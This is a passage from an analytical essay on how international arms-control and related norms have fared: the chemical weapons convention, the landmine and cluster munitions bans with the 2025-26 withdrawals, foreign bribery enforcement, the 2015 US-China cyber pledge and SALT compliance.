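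The concession was also smaller than it looked. Matthew Meselson, the biologist who had advised Kissinger on germ weapons, told a meeting in Switzerland at the start of May that the Gulf War had not led Washington to reaffirm its policy of retaliating in kind. According to the *Confidential Conference Notes* (1991) of that meeting, he thought the government had most probably decided against answering an Iraqi gas attack with gas. If so, Bush gave up a right his government had already decided not to use. The concession was weak evidence of commitment to the ban, but it was easy to check because inspectors could watch the stocks being destroyed.

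The concession therefore seems most likely to have sped up the treaty by removing an obstacle that the United States had itself created, without persuading the states that had other reasons to hold back. We can't be sure how much of the faster progress to credit to fairness, because the end of the Cold War and the shock of the Gulf War were also pushing states toward agreement.

### The record since 1997

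The convention has 193 members, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). Only Egypt, North Korea, South Sudan and Israel remain outside it, and Israel signed but never ratified.

Members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent, and the OPCW confirmed in July 2023 that they had destroyed all of it. Most of this was Russian or American. In 1989 the Soviet Union had told the United States that it held 40,000 tonnes, and the United States had put its own stock at 29,000. The treaty's deadline was 2007, with a possible extension to 2012, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. No member left in protest at the delay.

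The convention was only partly responsible for this. Congress had already ordered the US Army to destroy its old chemical weapons by 1999, and the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their stocks whether or not a wider treaty followed. The convention's clearest contribution was to eliminate the last few per cent, prevent replacements and let outsiders verify the work. It also led some states, including India, to declare stocks they had kept secret. Nobody can count the weapons that states have not declared.

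The convention's effect on the use of chemical weapons is harder to judge. States have used them in almost every decade since the First World War, as Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons* points out, but usually against people who could not retaliate with chemical weapons. This was already true before the convention took effect in 1997, so the pattern is weak evidence about whether the convention reduced their use.

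Syria is the worst case. In August 2013, before Syria had joined the treaty, a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburban area near Damascus, killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened air strikes, then called them off when Syria agreed to join and hand over its weapons. Inspectors oversaw the removal of about 1,300 tonnes, most of Syria's arsenal, but the chemical attacks continued. The Syrian government dropped chlorine on opposition-held towns, and in April 2017 it used sarin again, at Khan Shaykhun. It had evidently kept some sarin back or made more.

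Two poisonings with Novichok, a family of Soviet-developed nerve agents, showed that small quantities are enough to attack individuals. In March 2018 somebody used one against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, England. He survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after handling a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison. In August 2020 a similar agent nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. OPCW laboratories confirmed the poison in both cases. Western governments blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

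In Ukraine the evidence mostly concerns weaker chemicals. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. OPCW experts reported three times between November 2024 and June 2025 that they had found CS, a tear gas, in samples from the front, but they did not say who had used it. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence agencies said that Russian use of chemicals had become widespread. The convention allows police to use tear gas but bans armies from using it as a method of warfare. American forces had used it that way in Vietnam, and the United States maintained that this didn't count as chemical warfare.

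Iraq's experience in the 1980s suggested that a useful state could escape punishment for using chemical weapons, and the convention has only partly changed this. Russia shielded Syria in the Security Council, where in 2017 it vetoed the renewal of an investigation that had blamed the Syrian government. The treaty's members, who have no veto, then voted to let the OPCW identify those responsible, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in 2017, and Britain and France joined a second round of strikes in 2018, but the Security Council had not authorised these attacks and they did not threaten the government's survival.

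Russia has faced lighter consequences than Syria. More than twenty countries expelled about 150 Russian diplomats after the Salisbury attack, and in 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the OPCW's council. But no member requested a challenge inspection of any site, Russian or otherwise, in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps partly because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser. The obligations are equal, but the consequences of breaking them still depend a good deal on the violator's power and allies.

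### Were the weapons simply useless?

An older and more cynical explanation of the ban does not depend on fairness or stigma. The legal writer M. W. Royse argued in 1928 that the more effective a weapon is, the less likely states are to restrict it. On this view, governments gave up gas because they had little use for it.

The strongest states could promote an equal ban and still gain a strategic advantage from it. In 1991 an American-led coalition defeated Iraq without using chemical weapons, which Iraq had used in the past. The Christian Science Monitor's *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer* reported that many people read Bush's announcement that May as a sign that conventional weapons were enough. The United States also had nuclear weapons in reserve, so a ban that took chemical weapons away from everyone would leave it further ahead of most possible enemies.

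Weaker states had more to lose from a ban. More than twenty had chemical weapons programmes in 1991, and some in the Middle East saw theirs as a deterrent to Israel. India and Egypt, two of the countries that complained most about discrimination, responded differently to the chemical convention. India had always rejected the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else, but it joined the chemical convention at the start, declared a stockpile and destroyed it by 2009. Egypt accepted the nuclear treaty but has refused to join the chemical convention, even though its obligations are the same for every member.

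India joined the ban and Egypt did not because chemical weapons were more useful to Egypt. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974 and could do without gas, while Egypt had no nuclear weapons and a neighbour that did. If equal terms had mattered most, Egypt should have joined too. But they may have made India's choice easier, since a government that had spent decades denouncing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory would have found it very awkward to sign another unequal treaty.

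Iran's decision to join the ban is harder to explain by the usefulness of chemical weapons alone. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and it had seen what gas could do to its own soldiers. It ratified the convention in 1997, before Iraq had joined, and admitted the next year that it had once had a chemical weapons programme. The United States has since accused it of failing to declare everything.

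## What happened to the landmine ban when its supporters felt threatened?

Great powers shaped the bans on germ and chemical weapons and gained something from both. But charities and middle-sized countries such as Canada pushed through the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. They did so largely because mines kept killing farmers and children long after wars had ended. The United States, Russia and China never joined. This ban should have been unusually safe if norms suffer mainly from suspicion of their promoters, yet five European countries left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026.

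### A treaty designed to do little

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons already limited how armies could use mines and booby traps. It also banned weapons whose fragments don't show up on X-rays and prohibited the use of incendiary weapons on civilians. It provided no way to check for violations or punish them, and most observers think it did little to curb the weapons it covered.

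Mantilla (2023), in *Deflective Cooperation*, uses British, American, French, Mexican and Red Cross archives to explain why governments spent more than ten years negotiating a weak treaty. Countries outside the two Cold War blocs, including Sweden, Mexico, Austria and Yugoslavia, led a campaign to ban certain conventional weapons, which began at the UN in 1968. They had most of the votes. The superpowers opposed any restriction, but the wars and invasions of the time had exposed both to criticism, and neither wanted to be seen wrecking the talks, so they took part and steered the talks towards weak rules. Their diplomats slowed the debates on substance, exploited procedure, stirred up disagreement over the more controversial proposals and made it harder for countries with few resources to participate.

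Mantilla calls this deflective cooperation. States that dislike a proposal accept a version they know won't achieve its stated purpose, because agreeing relieves the pressure on them. So although fear of a bad reputation can hold a government to its own principles, it can also produce a treaty with little substance. Mantilla bases the theory on a single case, though he thinks it fits many others.

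States still use the convention to negotiate over new weapons. In November 2026 its members failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition.

### How the campaigners got around the great powers

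In May 1996 the members of the 1980 convention tightened its rules on mines. For example, they required anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves after a time. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition of charities founded in 1992, wanted a complete ban, but the convention's members could not pass one because they worked by consensus.

Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts how Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 states and 24 observers at a conference in Ottawa in October 1996 and ended it by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. The negotiations took place outside the UN's disarmament bodies, and only governments that had endorsed the goal of a ban could take full part. The final conference, held in Oslo in September 1997, could adopt a text by a two-thirds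 vote, so a government could no longer weaken the treaty just by withholding its agreement.

Richard Price's *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998) examines the campaign against landmines. Campaigners supplied facts that governments hadn't collected, such as how many people in Cambodia and Afghanistan had lost limbs. They also argued that mines violated a rule people already accepted, that soldiers must distinguish between combatants and civilians, because a mine can't do so. Price calls this use of an accepted rule grafting. It helped to reverse the burden of proof. Critics once had to show that mines did more harm than good, but by 1997 governments had to explain in public why they still needed them.

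In Oslo, the United States demanded an exception that would let it keep mines in South Korea to help stop an invasion from the North. It also asked for a nine-year delay before parts of the ban applied, permission to keep the anti-personnel mines that protected its anti-tank mines, and a right to leave if its supreme national interests were at stake. The other delegations rejected the Korea exception, which campaigners had argued would encourage every government with a dangerous border to ask for its own. On 17 September President Clinton announced that the United States would not sign.

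In the chemical weapons talks, other governments had also disliked an American exception, but they needed the United States because it owned so many of the weapons. Supporters of the mine ban decided they could go ahead without the United States. The treaty opened for signature in Ottawa in December 1997 and took effect in March 1999.

Few people doubted that the ban's promoters cared about the victims, but the promoters had so far sacrificed fairly little. Canada had destroyed its entire stock of 92,551 mines by the time it signed, and Britain and France gave up theirs too. But Canada's only land neighbour was its closest ally, and western Europe was safer than it had been for generations. A 1996 study of 26 past conflicts, commissioned by the Red Cross, found that anti-personnel mines had seldom made much difference to the outcome. The treaty also let armies keep their anti-vehicle mines.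 Canada gained a good deal of prestige as well.

### What the ban achieved

Members promise never to use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines, and the treaty allows no reservations. It gives them four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their mined land. Global Rift reports that 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines between them. Thirty-two members have cleared every known minefield, most recently Croatia in March 2026. The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 by 2024.

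Some members have broken the rules. Landmine Monitor (2025), the ICBL's annual survey, lists two that still hold stockpiled mines, Greece, whose deadline to destroy them passed in 2008, and Ukraine, whose deadline passed in 2010. Of the 32 members that have not finished clearing mined land, 26 have been working on it for twenty years or more. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, a fellow member, of laying mines along their disputed border, which Cambodia denied.

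The ban also seems to have influenced countries outside it. More than fifty countries once made anti-personnel mines. In 2025, Landmine Monitor counted twelve countries outside the treaty that still made them or had not ruled out doing so, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be making them. But outsiders have still used mines when they wanted them badly enough. Russia has laid mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022, and Myanmar's army has increased its use of them in the country's civil war. Iran and North Korea have reportedly mined parts of their borders.

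Casualties are harder to interpret. The worldwide total fell below 4,000 in 2013 and has since risen. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, some 84 per cent of them civilians. At least 1,955 people died, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). About half the casualties were in Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602), neither of which has joined the treaty. Many of the Syrian victims were refugees and other civilians returning home after the Assad government fell. The figures also include casualties from unexploded bombs and homemade mines, and in 2024 homemade mines hurt more people than factory-made ones. A rising total therefore doesn't show that members are ignoring the ban, though it shows how little the ban protects people in wars whose fighters reject it.

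### How American practice moved towards the treaty

The United States did not join the treaty, yet for years it behaved almost like a member. Bower's *Entrapping Gulliver* attributes this to rhetorical entrapment. Congress had stopped the export of anti-personnel mines in 1992, and in 1994 Clinton told the UN that he wanted to eliminate them eventually. Campaigners and sympathetic American politicians could then point to the gap between these statements and the government's policy.

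American officials tried to soften the criticism by conceding that mines did terrible harm to civilians, but they blamed long-lasting mines and argued that self-destructing ones were acceptable. They then had to look for alternatives to long-lasting mines and adjust military doctrine, tactics and purchasing. Each change left the armed forces less reliant on mines and made the next concession easier. George W. Bush's administration decided in 2004 to give up long-lasting mines. In 2014 the Obama administration stopped the use of any anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula. It also revealed that American forces had used only one such munition since 1991, in Afghanistan in 2002, as Just Security reported at the time.

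A simpler explanation for some of this is that American forces mostly fought abroad with control of the air, often against guerrillas, and had little use for minefields that would have hampered their own patrols. Bower's account better explains why the government felt it had to keep revising its policy on a weapon it hardly used. But both explanations predict the same behaviour until an administration wants mines again.

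The first Trump administration abandoned Obama's approach in 2020. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington research group, the new policy allowed the production and use of anti-personnel mines in future conflicts. President Biden went back to Obama's approach in June 2022. In November and December 2024, his administration announced that it would send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, even though Ukraine was a member of the treaty and the United States had not exported any for 32 years. The first announcement came shortly before a review conference of treaty members in Cambodia, where mine survivors joined a protest against the decision.

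In December 2025 the Trump administration withdrew Biden's policy. A memo from the Department of War (2025), the renamed Department of Defense, removed the geographic limits, let regional commanders authorise the use of mines, and ordered the armed forces to destroy only mines that were unsafe or no longer worked. It called for a permanent policy within 90 days. According to FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, there were reports in March 2026 that American forces had used anti-tank mines, which the treaty does not ban, in Iran.

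American restraint thus proved easy to reverse, mainly because it rested on presidential orders. If the Senate had approved the treaty, leaving it would have required formal notice and a public argument. But some of the older concessions survived. The memo still forbids long-lasting mines and requires other mines to self-destruct within 30 days. It also includes a promise to limit the risk to civilians, which suggests that the campaigners' framing of the problem has outlasted the policies it produced. The memo cites the 1980 convention's rules on mines, as amended in 1996, as the source of its legal limits. That weak agreement had given the United States a respectable standard it could meet while keeping the weapon.

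### How Britain came to champion the cluster munitions ban

Cluster munitions are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter many small explosives over a wide area. Some of these explosives fail to explode at once and then act much like mines. After Israel used large numbers of cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006, Norway began a process modelled on Ottawa. Britain, which had its own cluster munitions, at first preferred to keep the subject within the 1980 convention.

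Petrova argues in *Strategic Ambiguity, "Rhetorical Entrapment," and Arguing Dynamics in Negotiating Weapons Prohibitions* that two features of the new talks helped to trap reluctant governments. First, participants had to commit to the humanitarian aim, so they could no longer argue openly that military usefulness came first. Second, the aim was vague. In February 2007 governments agreed to ban cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians". Britain could sign this because it thought the ban would not cover its newer weapons, which were supposed to fail rarely.

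The vague wording made it easy for Britain to join, but it also shifted the argument to evidence. Campaigners produced studies from Lebanon showing that one of the types Britain meant to keep, the M85, failed to explode far more often in combat than in official tests. British officials had already agreed to judge the weapons by whether they caused unacceptable harm, so they had to dispute the findings or give way. In May 2008, during the final negotiations in Dublin, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would give up all its cluster munitions. It finished destroying them in 2013.

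Petrova's later article on Britain, *Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement* (2016), argues that the prospect of credit for leading the final push, as well as pressure, helped to turn Britain from a spoiler into a champion of the cluster munitions ban. Britain also won a concession that lets members take part in military operations with allies that haven't joined, which mattered greatly to it as a close partner of the United States. Britain has kept to the ban since, though without the pressure of a land border with Russia. When the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, Britain cited its treaty obligations and sent none, even though it was one of Ukraine's strongest supporters.

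### The withdrawals

Lithuania was the first country to leave the cluster munitions convention, after a parliamentary vote in July 2024 and an exit that took effect in March 2025. The government argued that it was a mistake to renounce a weapon that Russia was using freely. Lithuania had never owned any cluster munitions, so leaving affected only what it might do in future. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined the convention, so Lithuania had been the exception in its region.

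In March 2025, ministers from Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty, and Finland's prime minister followed in April. All five countries gave formal notice of withdrawal between late June and August.

| Country | Ratified or acceded | Parliament's vote to leave (for–against) | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 2005 | 66–14 | 27 December 2025 |
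| Lithuania | 2003 | 107–0 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 81–1 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 157–18 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 413–15 | 20 February 2026 |

The governments gave similar reasons. Russia had invaded a neighbour, wasn't bound by the treaty and was laying mines on a huge scale. Ukraine's foreign ministry, in a statement Global Rift quotes, said this created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". Countries with long borders and small armies also wanted a cheap way to slow an invasion until help arrived. Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk said his country aimed to be able to mine its borders within 48 hours if threatened, according to the Counter-IED Report. Finland said it remained committed to the treaty's humanitarian goals.

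The five governments left the treaty because they thought they might need landmines. None based its case for leaving on hypocrisy or hidden motives among the treaty's promoters.

Ukraine couldn't leave the treaty while it was at war. A member can normally leave six months after giving notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. In July 2025, Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, although the treaty has no provision for this. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that when members met in Geneva that December, they declared that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". Ukraine did not attend. By then, Landmine Monitor had found increasing signs that Ukraine was using anti-personnel mines, and its 2026 edition listed the country among the users.

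The members' response to the five withdrawals was milder. Their final report expressed "regret" and called the exits a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak, and Human Rights Watch (2025) had urged governments to be "loud and clear" in condemning the departures. But several of the treaty's original champions are military allies of the countries that left. Canada leads NATO's multinational brigade in Latvia, so its soldiers might one day depend on Latvian minefields. Although these governments were sincere in supporting the ban in 1997, they were not willing to punish an ally for leaving it in 2025.

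By late 2026 the five countries had moved from legal changes to procurement. Finland, Lithuania and Poland had planned new production. In *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines*, Overton (2026) warns that the plan could undo decades of humanitarian progress. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after it joined the ban. By comparison, clearance teams worldwide destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

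### How much of the norm is left?

The withdrawals are strong evidence that sincere promotion doesn't protect a norm when security gets worse. The five countries are democracies with a free press and active charities, where entrapment should work best. Yet their parliaments voted to leave by large majorities, one of them with no votes against. Critics could quote politicians' past promises, but voters who feared an invasion were unlikely to blame the politicians for changing their minds.

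None of the five countries was among the treaty's first members. The Baltic states ratified or acceded around the time they entered NATO and the EU, and Finland, which had long counted on mines to defend its border, did not join until 2012. This fits Finnemore and Sikkink's description of a norm cascade, in which governments adopt a norm partly because they want to belong. The same desire can also help governments abandon a norm. Four of the countries announced together that they intended to withdraw, and the fifth followed within weeks, so none had to face criticism alone.

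The withdrawals may also be evidence that the five governments still regarded membership as binding. They debated the decision in public, gave notice and waited six months. If they had thought the treaty meant nothing, they could have stayed in and made mines secretly, much as the Soviet Union signed the germ weapons ban and secretly broke it.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because these states want to deter Russia and could not have done so in secret. A minefield deters an invader only if the invader expects it. Ukraine's behaviour is better evidence. It is fighting for survival, which gives it a strong excuse, yet it looked for a legal way to do what it was doing and has left the scale of its mine use unclear. Cambodia denied Thailand's accusation. Governments that saw nothing wrong with the weapon would have less reason to be evasive.

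The withdrawals have so far been confined to one region. The treaty had 166 members before the five left and has 162 now, because Lebanon joined during the same period. Most of those 162 countries have no invasion to fear and no plans to use mines, so they give up little by staying. Norway's decision to stay is more informative because it has a land border with Russia, though a much shorter one than Finland's. Norway was also one of the treaty's original promoters. It may have stayed because early supporters are more committed, or only because its far north is easier to defend without mines.

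The norm therefore still seems to affect how governments acquire mines much more than whether they acquire them once they feel threatened. The norm will face a stronger test if one of the five lays mines in peacetime instead of storing them, or if countries far from Russia start to leave the treaty.

The treaty's exit clause may have sped up the withdrawals. A country at war can't leave, because the drafters wanted to stop members from dropping the ban just when it mattered most. A government that expects to be attacked therefore has to leave while it is still at peace, and Ukraine's position showed its neighbours what could happen if they waited. Anyone writing an exit clause for an AI agreement would face the same difficulty.

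## What became of other rules that a leading power promoted for its own benefit?

Sincere promoters could not keep five countries in the landmine treaty once those countries felt threatened, and openly selfish promoters might do worse. Three American efforts help test whether they do. The United States pressed other governments to outlaw foreign bribery after it had already banned its own companies from paying bribes. It threatened China with sanctions over the hacking of American companies, and China promised to stop. In the 1970s it negotiated limits on nuclear weapons, partly to steer the arms race towards technologies in which it was ahead. In each case other governments could see at least part of what the United States hoped to gain.

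### Foreign bribery

In the mid-1970s, investigations after the Watergate scandal revealed that large American companies had been bribing foreign officials. Congress made this a crime in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977. The Sunlight Foundation's *Influence Abroad* (2016) says that the chairman of Gulf Oil, one of the disgraced companies, testified in favour of the bill, while the main business lobbies called it unnecessary and unenforceable.

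After the United States banned its companies from bribing foreign officials in 1977, most of their foreign competitors could still pay bribes. France and Germany let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income. American firms complained that they were losing contracts, and in 1988 Congress asked the president to seek an agreement with the other members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. In December 1997 those countries and a few others signed a convention that requires every member to make foreign bribery a crime. Moral outrage had a good deal to do with the 1977 law, but the United States pressed other countries to adopt similar rules largely because its own firms were at a disadvantage.

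The convention does not penalize governments that neglect it. Members review one another's laws and publish the results, but much of the real pressure has come from American prosecutors. Brewster (2020) argues that the convention made this enforcement possible. Without it, each case against an American company helped that company's foreign rivals, but the convention let prosecutors pursue both and say that they were enforcing a principle the rivals' own governments had accepted.

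American prosecutors pursued foreign companies vigorously. In 2011 these made up 41 per cent of the companies under investigation but incurred 72 per cent of the penalties, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2012). Compliance Week described the unease of European companies at prosecutors who used any American connection to claim jurisdiction. In 2014 the engineering company Alstom agreed to pay a $772 million American penalty while it was selling its power business to an American competitor, General Electric, and some French politicians called this economic warfare. The figures don't show whether those politicians were right, because foreign companies may have paid larger bribes or had less to fear from prosecutors at home.

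France kept the rule despite its resentment. In 2016 it passed a stronger anti-corruption law, partly so that French authorities could handle cases that would otherwise go to the Americans. When Airbus settled bribery charges with France, Britain and the United States for €3.6 billion in 2020, France collected more than half.

Kaczmarek and Newman (2011), in *The Long Arm of the Law*, tested whether this was a wider pattern. They followed countries over time to see whether American prosecutions that reached into a country made it more likely to enforce its own foreign bribery law later. Countries that had experienced an American intervention were twenty times more likely to enforce their laws. But few countries were enforcing their laws at all, so even a twentyfold increase could leave many of them inactive. American prosecutors may also have gone first to places where evidence was already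 coming out and local authorities were preparing to act. That probably explains some of the difference, but the tendency would have to be very strong to explain all of it.

The United States then relaxed its own enforcement. On 10 February 2025, President Trump ordered a 180-day pause in most cases under the 1977 law. His order, quoted in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *FCPA Enforcement to Focus on Individuals, National Security, DOJ Says*, said that excessive enforcement "actively harms American economic competitiveness". American companies had made much the same complaint before 1997, but Washington responded then by binding their competitors instead of loosening the rule for Americans.

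The pause lasted four months. On 9 June the deputy attorney general, Todd Blanche, issued new guidelines aimed at "limiting undue burdens on American companies that operate abroad" and focusing on conduct that directly harms American national interests (quoted in Segall, Drew and Sawyer, 2026). He also told prosecutors to consider whether a foreign authority was willing and able to investigate the same conduct (Morrison Foerster, *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for June 2025*, 2025).

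The Justice Department closed roughly half of its foreign bribery investigations in 2025, according to Daily Journal's *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act enforcement faces major shift*. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which brings civil cases, started none that year, according to Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026), and had still started none by Arnold & Porter's next review in July 2026. Some enforcement continued. Prosecutors dropped some cases shortly before trial, but they also won convictions and indicted a corporation for the first time in 15 years, according to Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update* (2026). In November 2025 the telecoms company Millicom and its Guatemalan subsidiary settled a case over payments to officials in Guatemala, which Pillsbury calls the first major settlement since the pause.

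Nephew (2026), in *A Year Later*, concludes that the pause and staffing cuts weakened American enforcement and leadership. The effect on other countries is less clear. British, French and Swiss prosecutors set up a joint taskforce in March 2025, and Mondaq's *Anticorruption Enforcement and the FCPA* describes foreign authorities as increasingly assertive in filling the gaps. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that Australian and Brazilian authorities both resolved foreign bribery cases in the autumn of 2026. But these were long-running investigations, and bribery cases take years to build, so it is too early to know whether other governments will open as many new ones without American prosecutors behind them. Other governments will probably open fewer if Kaczmarek and Newman are right about the past.

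### The promise not to steal trade secrets

On 25 September 2015 President Obama and President Xi Jinping of China promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal trade secrets and other intellectual property for commercial gain, or knowingly help anyone else do so. American companies had many secrets worth stealing, and the US government said it did not spy on foreign companies to help American ones. The promise therefore required little change from the United States. It also left both governments free to hack each other for military and political purposes, which both were doing.

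Chinese officials had denied for years that their government stole trade secrets, and the 2013 leaks by Edward Snowden, an American intelligence contractor, gave them an effective reply. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American security company FireEye, quotes an editorial in the state-run *Global Times* that said American hacking "demonstrated the US' hypocrisy and arrogance". FireEye thought the leaks had weakened Washington's position just as it prepared to confront Beijing.

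The United States turned to penalties. In May 2014 it charged five Chinese army officers with stealing from American companies, the first time it had brought such charges against another government's personnel. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions against foreign hackers, and by the end of August newspapers reported that his officials were preparing them against Chinese companies and individuals. A week before Xi's visit, Obama warned publicly that the measures would show this was "not just a matter of us being mildly upset". China made the promise under threat of these sanctions. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed the same rule two months later.

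The agreement included no inspections, so the best public evidence came from companies like FireEye, which investigate break-ins for their customers. FireEye examined 262 intrusions made since early 2013 by 72 groups it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. Of these, 182 were on American networks. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that monthly intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), published the same day as FireEye's findings, reported that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its word.

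The timing doesn't fit that explanation well. The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. There was a further drop shortly before Xi's visit, which FireEye suggested might have been an attempt to avoid embarrassment. The company proposed several other causes:

- Xi was bringing the armed forces' hacking units under central control, and his campaign against corruption discouraged officers from using state resources for private business.
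- Public reports had exposed particular groups and their methods since early 2013.
- The American charges of May 2014 came just before the fall and may have made Beijing reconsider.

MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that some in the Obama administration credited American pressure for the decline. The timing fits that explanation, but it also fits the other two, and all three may be partly true.

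Some of the fall may not have been real. A sceptic interviewed in The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?* objected that the sample was small. Hackers were also learning to hide. FireEye described one group that switched to less detectable tools after a report exposed its old ones in late 2014. Another stopped breaking into American organisations but kept using American servers to attack targets elsewhere. Thirteen groups broke into company networks in the United States, Europe and Japan in the nine months after the promise.

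Even when an intrusion was proven, it was hard to tell whether it broke the agreement. Several groups targeted navigation technology, which has both military and commercial uses. Stealing it would break the agreement if the files went to a manufacturer but not if they went to the navy, and an investigator looking at the victim's network can't see where they end up.

In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men with working alongside the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, to steal from more than 45 technology companies and other organisations. The deputy attorney general, Rod Rosenstein, said this violated China's 2015 commitment, and China denied it. According to the charges, in about 2014, when FireEye's count was starting to fall, the hackers began to enter companies through the firms that managed the companies' computer systems.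 If so, part of the apparent improvement came from hackers changing their method.

The promise itself therefore probably had only a modest effect. American pressure may have mattered more, at least for a few years, but its effect did not depend on Chinese officials accepting the rule as fair.

### Nuclear limits that favoured American strengths

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced two agreements in May 1972. The ABM Treaty limited missile defences, and a five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers. Maurer argues in *Competitive Arms Control* (2022) that a central American aim was to steer the arms race towards areas where the United States had an advantage.

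The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union more land-based long-range missiles than the United States, 1,618 to 1,054. The OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, attributes the disparity to the American lead in technology. The agreement did not limit warheads, and the United States had begun to put several on each missile, so it could add a great deal of firepower without adding missiles.

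Not all historians see such a deliberate plan. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in a biography of the American negotiator Paul Nitze, portrays Nixon and Kissinger as wanting a deal mainly to improve relations with Moscow and caring much less about its details. The plan also went wrong. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* describes how the White House and the Pentagon resisted a ban on multiple warheads because they hoped to restore American superiority. They misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would develop multiple warheads of its own, and because it had more missiles, the lack of a ban gave it a chance to overtake the United States.

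Soviet suspicion of American motives changed the terms of the SALT negotiations but did not end them. In 1977 Soviet negotiators rejected an American proposal for deep cuts as an attempt to gain "unilateral advantage", as Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told senators in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978). The Americans revised the proposal, and the talks continued towards a second treaty, SALT II, with equal overall ceilings. Vance still expected the United States to come out ahead. He said the Soviet Union would have to dismantle about 300 missiles and bombers, while American programmes "could go forward as planned".

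### Why did both sides mostly comply?

Each government could count the other's missile silos by satellite, so neither needed to trust the other's reports. Both had promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide what the other was looking for. When something looked wrong, officials could raise it in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that met privately in Geneva.

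The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) describes how the two countries handled three questions about Soviet compliance. In 1973 the Americans noticed new Soviet silos that could have been illegal missile launchers. They asked the Soviet Union about the silos, watched them for several years and concluded that they were underground control posts. The Americans also asked about an air defence radar that seemed to be tracking missiles in a way the ABM Treaty prohibited, and the activity stopped soon afterwards. In 1976 the Soviet Union missed a deadline for dismantling 41 old launchers. It admitted this before the Americans could complain, and agreed not to begin sea trials of any more replacement missile submarines until it had finished dismantling them.

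The Soviet side complained too, saying that shelters over American missile silos blocked the view from above. Crews used the shelters, which covered about 2,700 square feet, to keep out the weather while they worked. The United States insisted that the shelters were legal, but cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979.

Sidney Graybeal, who had represented the United States on the commission, told the senators that he did not think Moscow would sign an agreement it would have to break to reach its military goals. Even undetected cheating had drawbacks, since an army can't rely on a weapon it can't test properly. But he warned that the "spirit of the agreement" meant little to the Soviets, who cared about the text. They had refused to define a "heavy" missile, for instance, so the Americans issued their own definition. The Soviet Union ignored it and deployed a much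 larger "light" missile, the SS-19, without violating the agreement.

This record is better evidence that two governments that distrust each other can keep an agreement than that the agreement restrained them. Both had negotiated limits that allowed most of what they wanted to build. Still, the questions led to changes in behaviour that neither side would have made without them. *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States*, an assessment of how well Washington could monitor SALT II, says that pressing Moscow in the commission had halted a growing pattern of concealment.

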